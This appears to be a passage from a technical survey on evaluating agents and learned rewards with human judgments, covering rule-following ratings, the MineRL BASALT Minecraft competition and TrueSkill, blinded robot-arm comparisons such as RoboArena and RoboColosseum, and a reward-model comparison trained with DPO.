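In Rescue World, the hierarchical policies averaged 4.76 for persistence and the flat ones 2.42. The averages for overall alignment were 4.64 and 3.46, while the safety ratings were similar for both methods. The similar safety ratings fit the theory, since a flat reward can express the safety rule because the state shows whether the robot is carrying something. The chopping rule in Kitchen produced the widest gap, 4.47 against 1.70. Qian and colleagues attribute this to chance playing a smaller part there. Obeying the chopping rule takes extra steps, so agents rarely do it by accident, whereas in Rescue World one of five policies trained with no rule satisfied the persistence rule completely.

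The researchers averaged each participant's ratings of the flat policies and of the hierarchical policies, then compared the two averages using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks each person's difference by size, ignoring direction, and adds up the ranks of the people who favoured one side. It then calculates how often a sum that extreme would occur if each person were equally likely to favour either side. Someone who rated the flat policies 2, 3 and 1 and the hierarchical ones 5, 4 and 5 contributes a single difference of 2.67. This is the right way to count, because more ratings from the same person can't substitute for more people. The differences in persistence and overall alignment were significant.

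Because the rules were explicit, the researchers could also write scoring functions for them by hand and run these on the same policies. The table compares the number of policies that every participant rated perfect with the number that got the maximum score from the scoring function. The counts are calculated from percentages in the paper.

| Rule | Flat, perfect from viewers | Flat, maximum from scoring function | Hierarchical, perfect from viewers | Hierarchical, maximum from scoring function |
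|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Safety | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Rescue World overall | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Chopping | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

The viewers' counts are close to those from the scoring functions, though equal counts don't prove that both picked the same policies. Where the counts differ, the viewers' is lower, as expected, because a single 4 from one person rules out a perfect record. The comparison gives some reason to trust the ratings. No such comparison was possible for the humanoid, because the only score available was speed, and the viewers' judgments conflicted with it.

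The table also helps with the problem that undermined the humanoid test. The Wilcoxon test treats people as the sample, so by itself it too shows only that other people would rate these policies the same way. But these viewers judged policies from many different rewards, and each reward can count as one trial of its method. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a random split of the policies would be at least as uneven as the one observed, gives a p-value of about 0.008 for persistence (1 of 8 against 10 of 13) and about 0.005 for chopping (1 of 10 against 10 of 14). These figures are rough because the trials are not fully independent. GPT-4o wrote the candidates in three batches per method, and hierarchical policies from one batch could share the same low-level policy. Even so, the results are evidence about the two methods, at least for GPT-4o with these prompts and rules, and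 the humanoid study has nothing comparable.

### What ratings lose and gain against choices

People use rating scales differently. If a strict viewer rates everything one point lower than a lenient one, that point cancels when the viewer's average for one policy is subtracted from their average for the other. Differences in spread remain, however. One viewer might rate two policies 5 and 1, while another who saw the same contrast might rate them 4 and 3. The first viewer's difference then counts four times as much in the group average. Ranking the differences limits the first viewer's influence but does not remove it. In a direct choice between the policies, each viewer would cast one vote.

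Ratings also have a maximum, so an average of 4.76 out of 5 leaves little room to distinguish a good hierarchical policy from a better one. Two policies that everyone rates 5 are tied, but a clear majority might still prefer one of them when shown both side by side.

A rating shows how well viewers thought each agent did, not just which one they preferred. The 15-to-5 vote for the revised gait doesn't show whether either humanoid ran well. The flat policies' average rating of 1.70 in Kitchen, by contrast, means that viewers thought they mostly broke the rule. If the hierarchical policies had also averaged below 2, the study would have shown that neither method worked, while a forced choice between them would still have produced a winner.

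The five-point scale of Qian and colleagues does this imperfectly because it defines only its two ends. Readers can't tell from the scale whether a 3.46 for overall alignment is acceptable in a rescue robot. For a rule such as "tomato, then onion, then lettuce", a yes-or-no question would have been easier to interpret. Ratings make more sense for rules that an agent can follow to a degree, such as keeping out of danger zones.

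### Two questions about intent

Participants in the user study rated how well the agents' behavior matched the written rules, whatever the rules' faults. With the comprehension checks, the study gives good evidence that the hierarchical policies followed the persistence and chopping rules as careful readers understand them, but no evidence that the rules were what anyone wanted. The researchers wrote the rules, and a participant who thought that a rescue robot should stay out of danger zones at all times could say so only in an optional comment.

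When people are asked which agent they prefer, they can consider things the stated goal leaves out. In the humanoid experiment the stated goal was speed, and a viewer asked "which one ran faster?" should have chosen the original. Fifteen of 20 people preferred the other one, which is a good sign that speed was a poor description of what people want from a running humanoid. But people can also base a preference on things unrelated to the task, and their votes don't show which considerations decided it.

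In Kitchen, asking viewers which agent they preferred could have been misleading. The task scores of agents trained on rewards that the researchers wrote by hand suggest that an agent following the chopping order needs about 30 steps to make the salad, while one trained with no rule needs about 25. Viewers who had never read the rule might well have preferred the faster agent. Nobody asked them, so this is a guess, but it means the flat policies could have had a high preference rate and still scored 1.70 for following the rule.

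Evaluators can ask the same viewers both questions, as long as they ask for the preference first, since people who have just read a rule will look for violations of it. If viewers prefer the agent that breaks the rule, either the rule leaves out something they care about, or it exists for a reason they don't know, such as a diner's allergy. Only the person who set the task can say which. To answer either question reliably, viewers also need to be able to tell what the agent did, and they are sometimes wrong even about whether it succeeded.

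## Minecraft tasks without a score

Raters in the MineRL BASALT competition (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) watched two players attempt the same task in the video game Minecraft. On a single form, they answered factual questions about what each player had achieved and then chose the better player. The competition took place in 2021 and 2022, and *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) released the 2022 judgements as a public dataset.

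The agents differed in more than their rewards. Some teams copied human play, some tried to fit rewards to preferences, and the winner relied heavily on hand-written scripts, so nobody can attribute a difference in results between two agents to their rewards alone. The protocol is still relevant because it works the same way however an agent was trained. If it compared two agents that differed only in reward, the result would be evidence about the rewards. It also addresses a problem in the off-road robot study, because each agent's score accounts for the opponents it faced.

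### Four tasks described in English

Each task came with a short English description and no reward function:

- FindCave: find a natural cave within three minutes, without digging down from the surface, and end the episode inside it.
- MakeWaterfall: build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains and take a scenic picture of it within five minutes. Minecraft has no camera, so the view at the moment the agent ends the episode counts as the picture.
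- CreateVillageAnimalPen: build a pen with a gate next to a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it within five minutes, without harming the village.
- BuildVillageHouse: build a house in the style of the village within 12 minutes, again without harming anything, and then turn around slowly to show it.

A program can detect flowing water, but it can't tell whether the view is scenic. In the original proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) also wanted a game that doesn't reveal the task. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly soon dies or gets stuck, so even agents driven only by curiosity, without any reward from the game, reach high scores. Minecraft players pursue so many different goals that an agent can't work out from the game which one the organisers had in mind.

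Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed, which is unrelated to the training seeds discussed earlier. The same world seed gives the same landscape and starting point. The organisers held out a set of seeds for testing (*BEDD* lists 11 per task), and the two videos in a comparison always used the same seed, making them a matched pair. Now that the seeds are public, they are a fair test only of agents whose developers haven't used them during development.

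The organisers also retrained the leading agents from the teams' code, with up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that the retrained agents from the first competition behaved much like the submitted ones. Retraining each agent once is a modest check, but the humanoid test included no retraining.

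### The form

The two videos appeared side by side as "Left Player" and "Right Player", under the task description. Raters could also watch examples of good attempts, with explanations of what made them good. The form then asked for four kinds of answer:

- Direct questions covered concrete achievements, such as whether a player had created a waterfall. Raters ticked left, right or both.
- Comparative questions covered quality, such as which player chose the better location or seemed more human-like. The options were left, right, draw and "not applicable".
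- The overall question asked which player was better, with left, right and draw as options.
- A written justification of at least 100 characters had to follow.

The dataset's 3,049 comparisons contain 27,905 answers to the overall question and the sub-questions, about nine per comparison. Answers within the same comparison are not independent, because a rater who dislikes one video may mark it down on every question.

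Raters answered the sub-questions before the overall question and were told that the sub-questions might help them decide. This order keeps their attention on the task description. But a rater who has just decided that one player looks like a bot may hold it against that player in the overall choice, even though none of the descriptions requires players to look human. That could have widened the gap between human players and agents. Putting the overall question first on half the forms would show the size of this effect.

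### Who judged, and what it cost

The organisers hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Applicants needed at least 10,000 completed jobs, an acceptance rate of at least 99%, and a score of at least 65% on a Minecraft quiz. The organisers then read the raters' written justifications and discarded 417 answers (12%) for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), their account of the 2022 competition, reports that the justifications helped substantially with this filtering. Without them, random clicks would have been hard to detect, whereas text pasted into several forms is easy to spot. The same filter would probably catch less today, since a careless worker can ask a language model for a new paragraph each time.

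The remaining 3,049 comparisons came from 65 people, and the busiest supplied about 10%. This kept any one person's taste from dominating the ranking, which could happen with three raters.

The comparisons took 273 hours in total, or about 5.4 minutes each. That is at least 60 times as long as Christiano and colleagues' raters needed for a pair of short clips. The organisers had expected each comparison to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for it, intending a rate of $15 an hour, but the actual rate was about $44. They spent $14,849 in total, or $4.87 for each comparison they kept.

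Raters took 6.3 minutes on average to compare two videos in the house task, although each video could run for up to 12 minutes. Unless most of the agents stopped early, raters must have skipped some of the footage. They could easily have missed a player breaking a villager's wall, which takes a few seconds.

### From choices to ratings

The organisers turned the overall choices into ratings with TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill is much like the Bradley-Terry model, but it uses a normal distribution instead of a logistic one and also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

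1. Every agent gets a mean and an uncertainty, which is a standard deviation. The usual starting values are 25 and 8.33, so a new agent's skill has a 95% probability of lying between about 8 and 42.
2. An agent's performance in one match is its skill plus random noise with standard deviation β. A good agent can therefore lose in an unlucky world.
3. The agent with the higher performance wins if the gap exceeds a fixed draw margin. A smaller gap gives a draw, as *SelfGoal* (2024) sets out.
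4. After each result, the winner's mean rises and the loser's falls. A draw pulls the two means together.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the update for a win when draws are impossible. Let the winner have mean m₁ and uncertainty s₁, and the loser m₂ and s₂. Then

c = √(2β² + s₁² + s₂²) and t = (m₁ - m₂) / c

new m₁ = m₁ + (s₁² / c) × v(t)

new s₁² = s₁² × [1 - (s₁² / c²) × v(t) × (v(t) + t)]

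where v(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t divided by the area to its left. It is small when the favourite wins and large after an upset. The loser's mean falls by (s₂² / c) × v(t).

Suppose that β is 4.17 and two new agents are compared. The winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both uncertainties shrink from 8.3 to 7.2. If a new agent instead beats an established one with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 1, the new agent gains 5.4 points, while the established one loses only 0.08 because many earlier results already support its rating.

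Under Elo, the loser would give up as many points as the winner gained. Milani and colleagues chose TrueSkill partly because it changes new agents' ratings quickly and established agents' ratings slowly, and because it gives the uncertainty of each rating. They also point out that it can handle more than two players at once, although their raters compared only two at a time.

The software also used the uncertainties to choose which videos the raters saw. It picked pairs whose result should reduce uncertainty the most, so it didn't spend money on repeatedly confirming that an expert beats a random agent. This makes raw win rates misleading, because an agent usually matched with equals will win about half its matches, however good it is. TrueSkill corrects for this by giving more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

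The choice of rating system may not affect the order much. *GROOT* (2023), which compared six Minecraft agents and a human, found the same ranking with TrueSkill and Elo. TrueSkill's uncertainty estimates don't cover everything that could change a ranking. They treat results as independent, even when many come from the same rater, and leave out variation between training runs. In 2021 the top three teams' scores were so close (0.67, 0.61 and 0.55) that Shah and colleagues thought repeating the evaluation might reorder them.

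### A random agent and two experts

To combine ratings across the four tasks, the organisers took each agent's rating on a task, subtracted the task's average rating, and divided by the standard deviation of the task's ratings, or by 1 if the standard deviation was less than 1. This minimum prevented tiny differences from becoming large ones on tasks where all agents behaved alike. Each agent's final score is the average of its four normalised ratings.

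| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | -0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Cloning baseline | -0.43 | -0.23 | -0.19 | -0.42 | -0.32 |
| Random agent | -1.80 | -1.29 | -1.14 | -1.16 | -1.35 |

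The cloning baseline is a model that the organisers trained to copy human players' actions. GoUp combined a similar model with image detectors and scripts, including fixed sequences of actions for building a house.

A score of 0 is the average of whoever took part. The team KAIROS won in 2021 with 0.67 and scored -0.36 in 2022 with a different method, but the second agent wasn't necessarily worse, because the opponents had changed. The random agent and the human experts provide reference points for the 2022 scores. If the random agent is set to 0 and the average of the two humans to 100, GoUp gets 57, UniTeam 41 and the cloning baseline 28. These are rescaled ratings, so GoUp's 57 doesn't mean that it completed 57% of the work.

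GoUp won comfortably, but comparison with the human players shows that even the best agent was well short of a competent player on every task. Comparison with the random agent shows that the baseline, which ranked below most of the leading teams, had still learned something useful. The random agent also provides a check on the raters, since a high rating for random button presses would mean that they weren't watching or that the question was bad.

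Future evaluations can keep the same recordings in the pool and rescale new scores against them if new raters apply similar standards. The human recordings are a demanding upper reference because the players were two of *BEDD*'s authors and knew the tasks well. Their scores still differed by 0.58 on the cave task, so two people aren't enough to define a precise human level.

Milani and colleagues describe two 2022 teams, KAIROS and KABasalt, that worked with rewards fitted to human preferences. The teams scored -0.36 and -0.38, about the same as the cloning baseline. The results are disappointing, but the two systems differed from the baseline in too many ways to blame the rewards.

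The 2021 team NotYourRL had a clearer failure. Its learned reward predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of the final submission. The preferences came from automatic rules, such as ranking human clips above agent clips and later clips above earlier ones, and a reward can predict those rankings without measuring what makes a good waterfall.

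### What the sub-questions add

GoUp scored 1.21 on MakeWaterfall, the highest of any agent, and the sub-questions show what it did well. Milani and colleagues found that it created waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players' than the other agents did, but scored poorly on every other question, including location and the quality of the picture. On FindCave, it searched reasonably well and reached areas likely to contain caves, but often failed to find one. The researchers suspect that its cave detector was at fault, which is more useful for a developer to know than its score of 0.31.

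The waterfall result also makes it less likely that raters marked a player up or down on every criterion, since they gave GoUp credit for the waterfall and little for the rest. But this analysis covers only 394 comparisons among the six players in the table, or about 33 appearances per player on each task, so only large differences are informative.

An agent can do well on some sub-questions by doing nothing. In the two village tasks, raters said whether each player had harmed the village. The random agent can score well here because it wanders about without building a pen or a house, so it has little opportunity to do harm. Milani and colleagues name harm as the one factor on which a random agent shouldn't be expected to do badly. A developer who looked only at harm would prefer an agent that never attempts the task, so the harm answers are informative only alongside the answers about what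 the player built.

The written justifications can show why a player won a comparison. In one waterfall comparison, the rater chose a player who hadn't finished the task because that player could at least move around, while the other couldn't get up the mountainside. The overall choice counts as a win, the same as if the player had made a beautiful waterfall.

Summarising the justifications with software was less helpful. The software classed 65% of those involving the cloning baseline as positive in tone, and 63% of those involving the random agent, although the two agents' ratings differed by more than a point. One likely reason is that raters were explaining why one player was better, so they could write a positive paragraph even when comparing two poor players.

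### Later uses of the benchmark

Milani and colleagues released the videos and comparisons so that researchers could test a new agent without paying for the whole evaluation again. Each 2022 agent appeared in about 359 comparisons. At the same price per comparison, collecting that many for one new agent would cost about $1,750 and take 32 hours of raters' time.

Even that is a lot for a developer who wants to test an agent every week, so *BEDD* proposes automated judges for quick feedback and people for the final evaluation. *PlaySuite* (2026), a benchmark of other video games, has a model watch recordings and rate progress on a five-level scale, though progress through a game is easier to agree on than the beauty of a waterfall. On 60 recordings, the model came within one level of individual human ratings 90.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% between humans who didn't know which agent they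 were watching. Two other models did so only 77.3% and 81.2% of the time, so each automated judge needs to be checked against people.

Two later papers use the BASALT results without collecting new human comparisons. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), which describes UniTeam's method, reprints the competition scores. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, trained a new agent, Mirror, with the help of the BASALT demonstration videos. One part of Mirror generates a video of what should happen next, and another learns by trial and error which actions will bring it about. Ryu and colleagues report success rates instead of preferences:

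| Task | Mirror | GoUp | Cloning | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 36% | 27% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 36% | 0% | 100% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0% | 18% | 0% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0% | 91% | 0% | 100% |

The agents' percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, which is consistent with each agent making one attempt on each of the 11 test seeds. If so, 36% is 4 successes in 11 attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 69%.

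Success rates are easy to collect and interpret, but they leave out much of what the 2022 raters saw. GoUp's 91% success rate on houses looks close to human performance, yet the raters scored its houses at 1.11, against about 2.3 for the experts. On waterfalls, Mirror and GoUp tie at 36%. Ryu and colleagues mention that GoUp sometimes placed the water and then stopped moving while underwater, whereas Mirror got out. The task asked for a beautiful waterfall and a scenic picture, and the tied success rates don't show which agent's attempts people would prefer.

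## Robot arms compared at seven universities

Two Minecraft players can start from exactly the same world, but with a physical robot, someone has to reset the scene before the second policy runs, for example by putting a cup back on the table. That person may favour one of the policies. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) addresses this possible bias with a blind comparison. Evaluators at seven universities used it to compare seven robot policies in 612 pairs.

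The policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They learned from recorded demonstrations and differ in their pretrained starting model and in how they encode movements. As with the Minecraft agents, the results therefore don't provide evidence about learned rewards, but the procedure shows how to blind a trial that a person has to set up by hand.

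All the evaluators used the DROID setup, which consists of a seven-jointed Franka arm with a gripper, a camera on the wrist and at least one more camera beside the arm. The arm stands on a mobile table, so an evaluator can wheel it to a new scene.

### One comparison from start to finish

1. The evaluator asks a central server for a pair, and the server draws two policies at random.
2. The policies run on remote computers. The evaluator gets two network addresses and no names.
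3. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction, such as to close a drawer.
4. The first policy runs until it finishes or reaches a time limit. The evaluator restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the second.
5. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the better one and writes down why.

Only the two runs within a pair have to match, so one evaluator can test two policies on folding a towel while another tests a different two on a drawer. Conventional robot benchmarks require every lab to rebuild the same tasks, down to the lighting and camera angles. This takes so much work that most of them cover only a few tasks.

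### Why the operator must be blind too

If the policy names were hidden only from the judge, the operator could still bias the result. An operator who knew that the pair included their own lab's policy, which handles cups well and cloth badly, could ask for a cup to be moved. The videos would then show that policy winning fairly, and a blind judge could not detect the bias. RoboArena draws the two policies before the operator chooses a task, so visible names would create this temptation in every comparison.

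Deliberately or not, the operator can also set an object down a little closer to the gripper, turn a handle towards it, or allow a few extra seconds for a run that is going badly.

In RoboArena, the person who operates the robot also judges the policies, and some of these evaluators had a stake in the outcome. Karl Pertsch, who ran some of the evaluations, was first author of the paper that introduced the method behind the strongest policy. If he had been able to see the policies' names, readers would have had reason to discount his comparisons.

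A network address hides a policy's identity less well than a fresh label for every pair. Unless the addresses change, an evaluator who has seen several sluggish runs from one address may expect the next to be sluggish too. This will get worse when the system opens to outside teams as planned, because those teams will host their own policies and could recognise their own address. They will also earn a credit for each comparison they run, which they can use to have their own policy tested, so many evaluators will be competitors. Routing every run through the central server under a new label would stop evaluators from recognising a policy by its address.

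Evaluators can recognize some policies by their behavior, whatever the label. Atreya and colleagues report that the policy that encoded movements most crudely often didn't move at all.

Blinding also doesn't prevent the operator from seeing the first run before resetting the scene for the second. An operator who has just watched the gripper slip off a mug may set the mug down at an angle that makes it easier to grasp. Over many pairs this should favour no policy, as long as the running order is random.

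### A ranking that allows for task difficulty

The Bradley-Terry model treats all comparisons as if they took place under the same conditions. In RoboArena the task changes every time. Some tasks defeat nearly every policy, and a policy that is good with cups may be poor with tools. Atreya and colleagues therefore extend the model by assuming that each comparison belongs to one of several hidden groups of tasks. The chance that policy A solves a task in group t is

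q_A = σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t - τ_t)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-x)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. θ_A is the policy's general ability and τ_t is the difficulty of the group. The offset ψ_A,t allows A to be better or worse at these tasks than its general ability suggests. A wins if it solves the task and B doesn't:

P(A wins) = q_A × (1 - q_B)

The model averages this over the groups, weighted by how common each group is. Nobody labels the tasks, so the software alternates between estimating which group each comparison probably belongs to and adjusting the other numbers to fit the recorded preferences.

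Suppose A has a 0.2 chance of solving a hard task and B has a 0.1 chance. A wins with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and B wins with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. In almost all of the remaining 0.74, both fail. The table adds two easier tasks, changing only the difficulty τ.

| Task | A's chance | B's chance | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both fail | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
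| Hard | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

Policy A takes 69% of the outright wins in every row, as the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula would predict from the gap in ability. Difficulty changes how often there is an outright winner, but only the offsets can change which policy is more likely to win. The hard and easy tasks also produce the same numbers of wins, so you can't tell from a record of winners whether a task was hard or easy.

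If an evaluator prefers one of two failed attempts, the model treats the preferred policy as having solved the task. An appendix adds ties, but its formula gives a tie on the hard task a probability of at most 0.24, so win, loss and tie together add up to no more than 0.50. The section on skipped comparisons discusses how to count joint failures. The default setting also uses 60 groups, so the model fits 420 offsets for seven policies to only 612 comparisons. A penalty pulls the offsets towards zero, but the individual values still can't mean much. It is safer to use the model only to rank the policies, and to check whether the rankings are right.

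### How well the ranking held up

To get a reference ranking for this check, the researchers had the evaluator also run the other five policies on the same task after each comparison and score their progress. They then ranked the policies by average progress score across all 612 × 7 = 4,284 runs.

Atreya and colleagues compared the pairwise method with a conventional evaluation that used 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy in a narrower set of environments. They used two measures of agreement with the reference. The first was the Pearson correlation. The second takes, for each policy, the largest true performance gap among the pairs that a ranking puts in the wrong order, then averages these gaps across policies, so swapping two nearly equal policies adds little to the average.

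The pairwise rankings correlated better with the reference than the conventional evaluation did. The model that included task difficulty correlated best, ahead of Elo and ordinary Bradley-Terry. Tests on random subsets of the data showed that about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. Each policy runs about 29 times in 100 comparisons, so this took no more robot time than the conventional method.

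The comparison somewhat favored the preferences, because the reference comes from the same scenes and evaluators, and 1,224 of its 4,284 runs are the ones the evaluators compared. The conventional evaluation predicted the same reference from other tasks. The result is good evidence that a sample of pairs can replace running every policy on every task, but weaker evidence that the ranking would hold in an eighth laboratory. With only seven policies, misplacing one or two can also change a correlation a lot.

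NVIDIA reports that the rankings on its own robot benchmark correlate strongly with RoboArena's Elo scores. This gives RoboArena some outside support, though several RoboArena authors work at NVIDIA. The two benchmarks are separate.

The overall ranking also depends on which tasks the evaluators chose. According to a language model's summary of their comments, the strongest policy, π0-FAST-DROID, usually beat its rivals at picking things up and handling cloth, but did worse than they did at using tools and at opening and closing things. A lab that mainly needs a robot to open drawers might do better with a lower-ranked policy.

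### Equal progress but a clear preference

In 11% of comparisons, the preference didn't match the progress scores. The evaluator either gave both policies the same score but preferred one, or preferred the one with the lower score. The paper gives seven examples of equal scores, with the evaluators' reasons. In one, both policies closed a drawer most of the way, but one went straight for it while the other was distracted by plastic food. In another, both put down a cup, but one then kept grabbing it again. In a third, neither managed to put a cloth on a screwdriver, and the evaluator chose the one that at least left it near a banana.

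The instructions let evaluators decide what made a policy better, so they could count such things. Whether those things should count as part of the intent varies from case to case.

One arm kept grabbing the cup, which the person giving the instruction almost certainly didn't want. The progress score doesn't capture this because it records the furthest point a policy reached, so a robot could score 100 and then undo its work. In this case, the human preference is closer to the intent than the score is.

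Speed usually matters to the person who gave the instruction, since few people want to wait two minutes for a drawer to close. But a slow arm may be better next to a child or a wine glass, and a short instruction doesn't specify the speed. Researchers can time each run and report the times separately, so readers can decide how much speed matters.

Apparent confidence is a more doubtful reason to prefer a policy. One evaluator favored one for its more decisive motions and wrote that the other had solved the task by chance after several attempts. This prediction about reliability is relevant, but it rests on a single run, and a robot can also move decisively towards the wrong object.

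Researchers could test the prediction with RoboArena's data by taking the pairs with equal progress and checking whether the preferred policy succeeded more often on other tasks of the same kind. If it didn't, the evaluators were judging style. Atreya and colleagues don't run this test, but they recommend publishing progress-based and preference-based rankings side by side. Their reference ranking uses progress alone, so it can't show whether the extra information in the preferences is useful.

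### Taking the operator out

In October 2025, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues moved the comparisons into simulation with *RobotArena ∞*. They object that RoboArena needs people to reset scenes and run robots, and covers only DROID scenes and policies adapted to DROID. Their software turns a frame from a real robot video into a simulated scene. It estimates the camera's position, rebuilds the objects in 3D, fills in the background and tunes the simulated arm to move like the recorded one. Every policy starts from exactly the same conditions, and no human operator needs to be blinded to which policy is running.

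Raters only had to watch videos, so the researchers could hire them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, as the Minecraft organisers had done. The raters made 8,749 blind comparisons of six policies in 70 scenes. Each rater's first ten pairs had obvious answers, and the rater needed at least eight correct to continue. Someone guessing between left and right would pass about 5% of the time.

Raters had to describe what each robot did before choosing a winner or declaring a tie. Jangir and colleagues say that requiring written explanations made the judgements more accurate. Writing the description first probably helps, because a rater who must write "picked up the carrot and dropped it" has to watch for the drop. In the Minecraft study, raters wrote their justification after choosing, so they could invent one to fit the choice.

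The ranking uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and leaves out ties. Its margins of error, like TrueSkill's, are calculated as if one rater's comparisons were independent of each other. π0 and X-VLA ranked highest of the six policies. An automated judge that scored progress from the videos and the simulator's data ranked all six in the same order as the raters did.

Simulation removes the operator's influence, but it makes the ranking's implications for real robots much less certain. Jangir and colleagues compared three of the policies in simulation and on a real robot, using one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two succeeded in both settings and the third failed in both. This agreement is encouraging but far too little evidence to validate a ranking of six policies. The simulated policies also had no wrist camera, and current simulators handle delicate contact badly, for example when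 a robot plugs in a charger.

### Paid operators at 124 sites

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, kept the physical robots and hired up to 30 full-time operators to run them. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, they collected 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories. As in RoboArena, the operator invents the task, runs two policies labelled A and B one after the other, and records a preference, progress scores and written comments. The operator can declare a tie and also rates the task's difficulty from 1 to 10.

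The eight competitors were five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The general-purpose models looked at camera images and sent the arm one movement command at a time. Each command needed a round trip to the provider's servers, so these models acted much more slowly than the VLAs. Despite the labels, an operator could probably tell within seconds which kind was running. In the 901 comparisons between a general-purpose model and a VLA, the general-purpose model made more progress in 394 and the VLA in 265, and they tied in 242. Operators curious to see a chatbot move a robot arm could have slightly biased that result through how they set up the scene or scored the attempts.

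Although the operators recorded preferences, the main ranking ignores them and uses only whether each policy completed the task. A graceful failure therefore counts the same as a clumsy one. The model is a simpler relative of RoboArena's:

P(policy p succeeds on task t) = σ(θ_p - β_t)

where θ is ability and β is difficulty. Because the model sees each policy's own result, it can distinguish the hard task in the table above from the easy one. Two failures suggest that a task is hard, and two successes that it is easy.

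Each task appears in only one comparison, so the model has just two results for estimating its difficulty and also uses the operator's difficulty rating. It assumes that tasks with a higher rating are harder on average, but lets the results move any single task away from that average. This helps only if the ratings are independent of the results. Operators record the rating together with their preference, and someone who has just watched two robots fail may well rate the task as harder than they would have beforehand, in which case the model would count the same evidence twice. Asking for the rating before the first run would prevent this.

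No competitor completed more than 13% of its tasks in any of six categories, such as stacking or opening things. To see whether the ranking depended on the sites, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the competitors separately in each. For two types of robot, about 85% of competitor pairs had the same order in both halves. For the SO-101, a low-cost arm, only 59% did, barely more than the 50% expected from random rankings, so pooling comparisons from many sites doesn't guarantee that the ranking will hold at new ones.

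### What open-ended tasks make difficult

Nguyen and colleagues criticise RoboArena because its free choice of tasks makes it hard to vary one factor at a time. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation and give camera angle and object position as examples of such factors. If a policy loses on a dim table with a shiny cup, nobody can tell whether the light or the cup caused the loss.

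This matters less when comparing two rewards, because both policies in a pair face the same task. The reward can still be the only systematic difference between them, however much the tasks vary. Variety is even useful, since a reward that helps only in one carefully arranged scene isn't worth much. But varied tasks make it hard to tell why a reward helped or where it stops helping.

RoboColosseum keeps the open-ended comparisons and adds a separate track with 20 fixed tasks. Each VLA trains on the same 100 demonstrations of a task and then attempts it 25 times, with written criteria for success and partial progress. The two tracks rank the five VLAs very differently. On the Franka arm, π0.5 came last of the five in the open-ended track and first in the fixed one. The tracks use different tasks, training and measures, so this doesn't show that either ranking is wrong.

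The fixed tasks do reveal where a policy fails. When the task was to close a laptop, π0.5 got the lid nearly shut in all 25 attempts and closed it fully in 17. MolmoAct2 got it nearly shut in 24 but closed it fully in only 7. A developer can conclude that MolmoAct2 needs work on the last part of the movement. That would be hard to discover from single attempts at thousands of different tasks.

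## Nine reward models tested by public vote

The robot policies in these contests differed in too many ways for anyone to attribute a win to the reward. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) made the reward nearly the only difference. They trained nine copies of one language model by the same recipe, each with a different learned reward, and had the public vote blind on their answers. The models are long out of date, but the design is still one of the cleanest ways to compare rewards using human votes.

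Language model researchers call a learned reward a reward model. Frick and colleagues chose nine popular general-purpose reward models that scored well on an existing benchmark, because they expected them to be the hardest to tell apart.

### The same answers, ranked nine ways

The base model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from users of Chatbot Arena, the website that later hosted the vote. Each reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, its highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" one, and an answer from a random place in its ranking became the "rejected" one. The random places were the same for all nine reward models.

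The researchers then trained a copy of the base model on each set of pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method needs no reinforcement learning loop. For each pair, the model pays the penalty

-ln σ(τ × [ln(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) - ln(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

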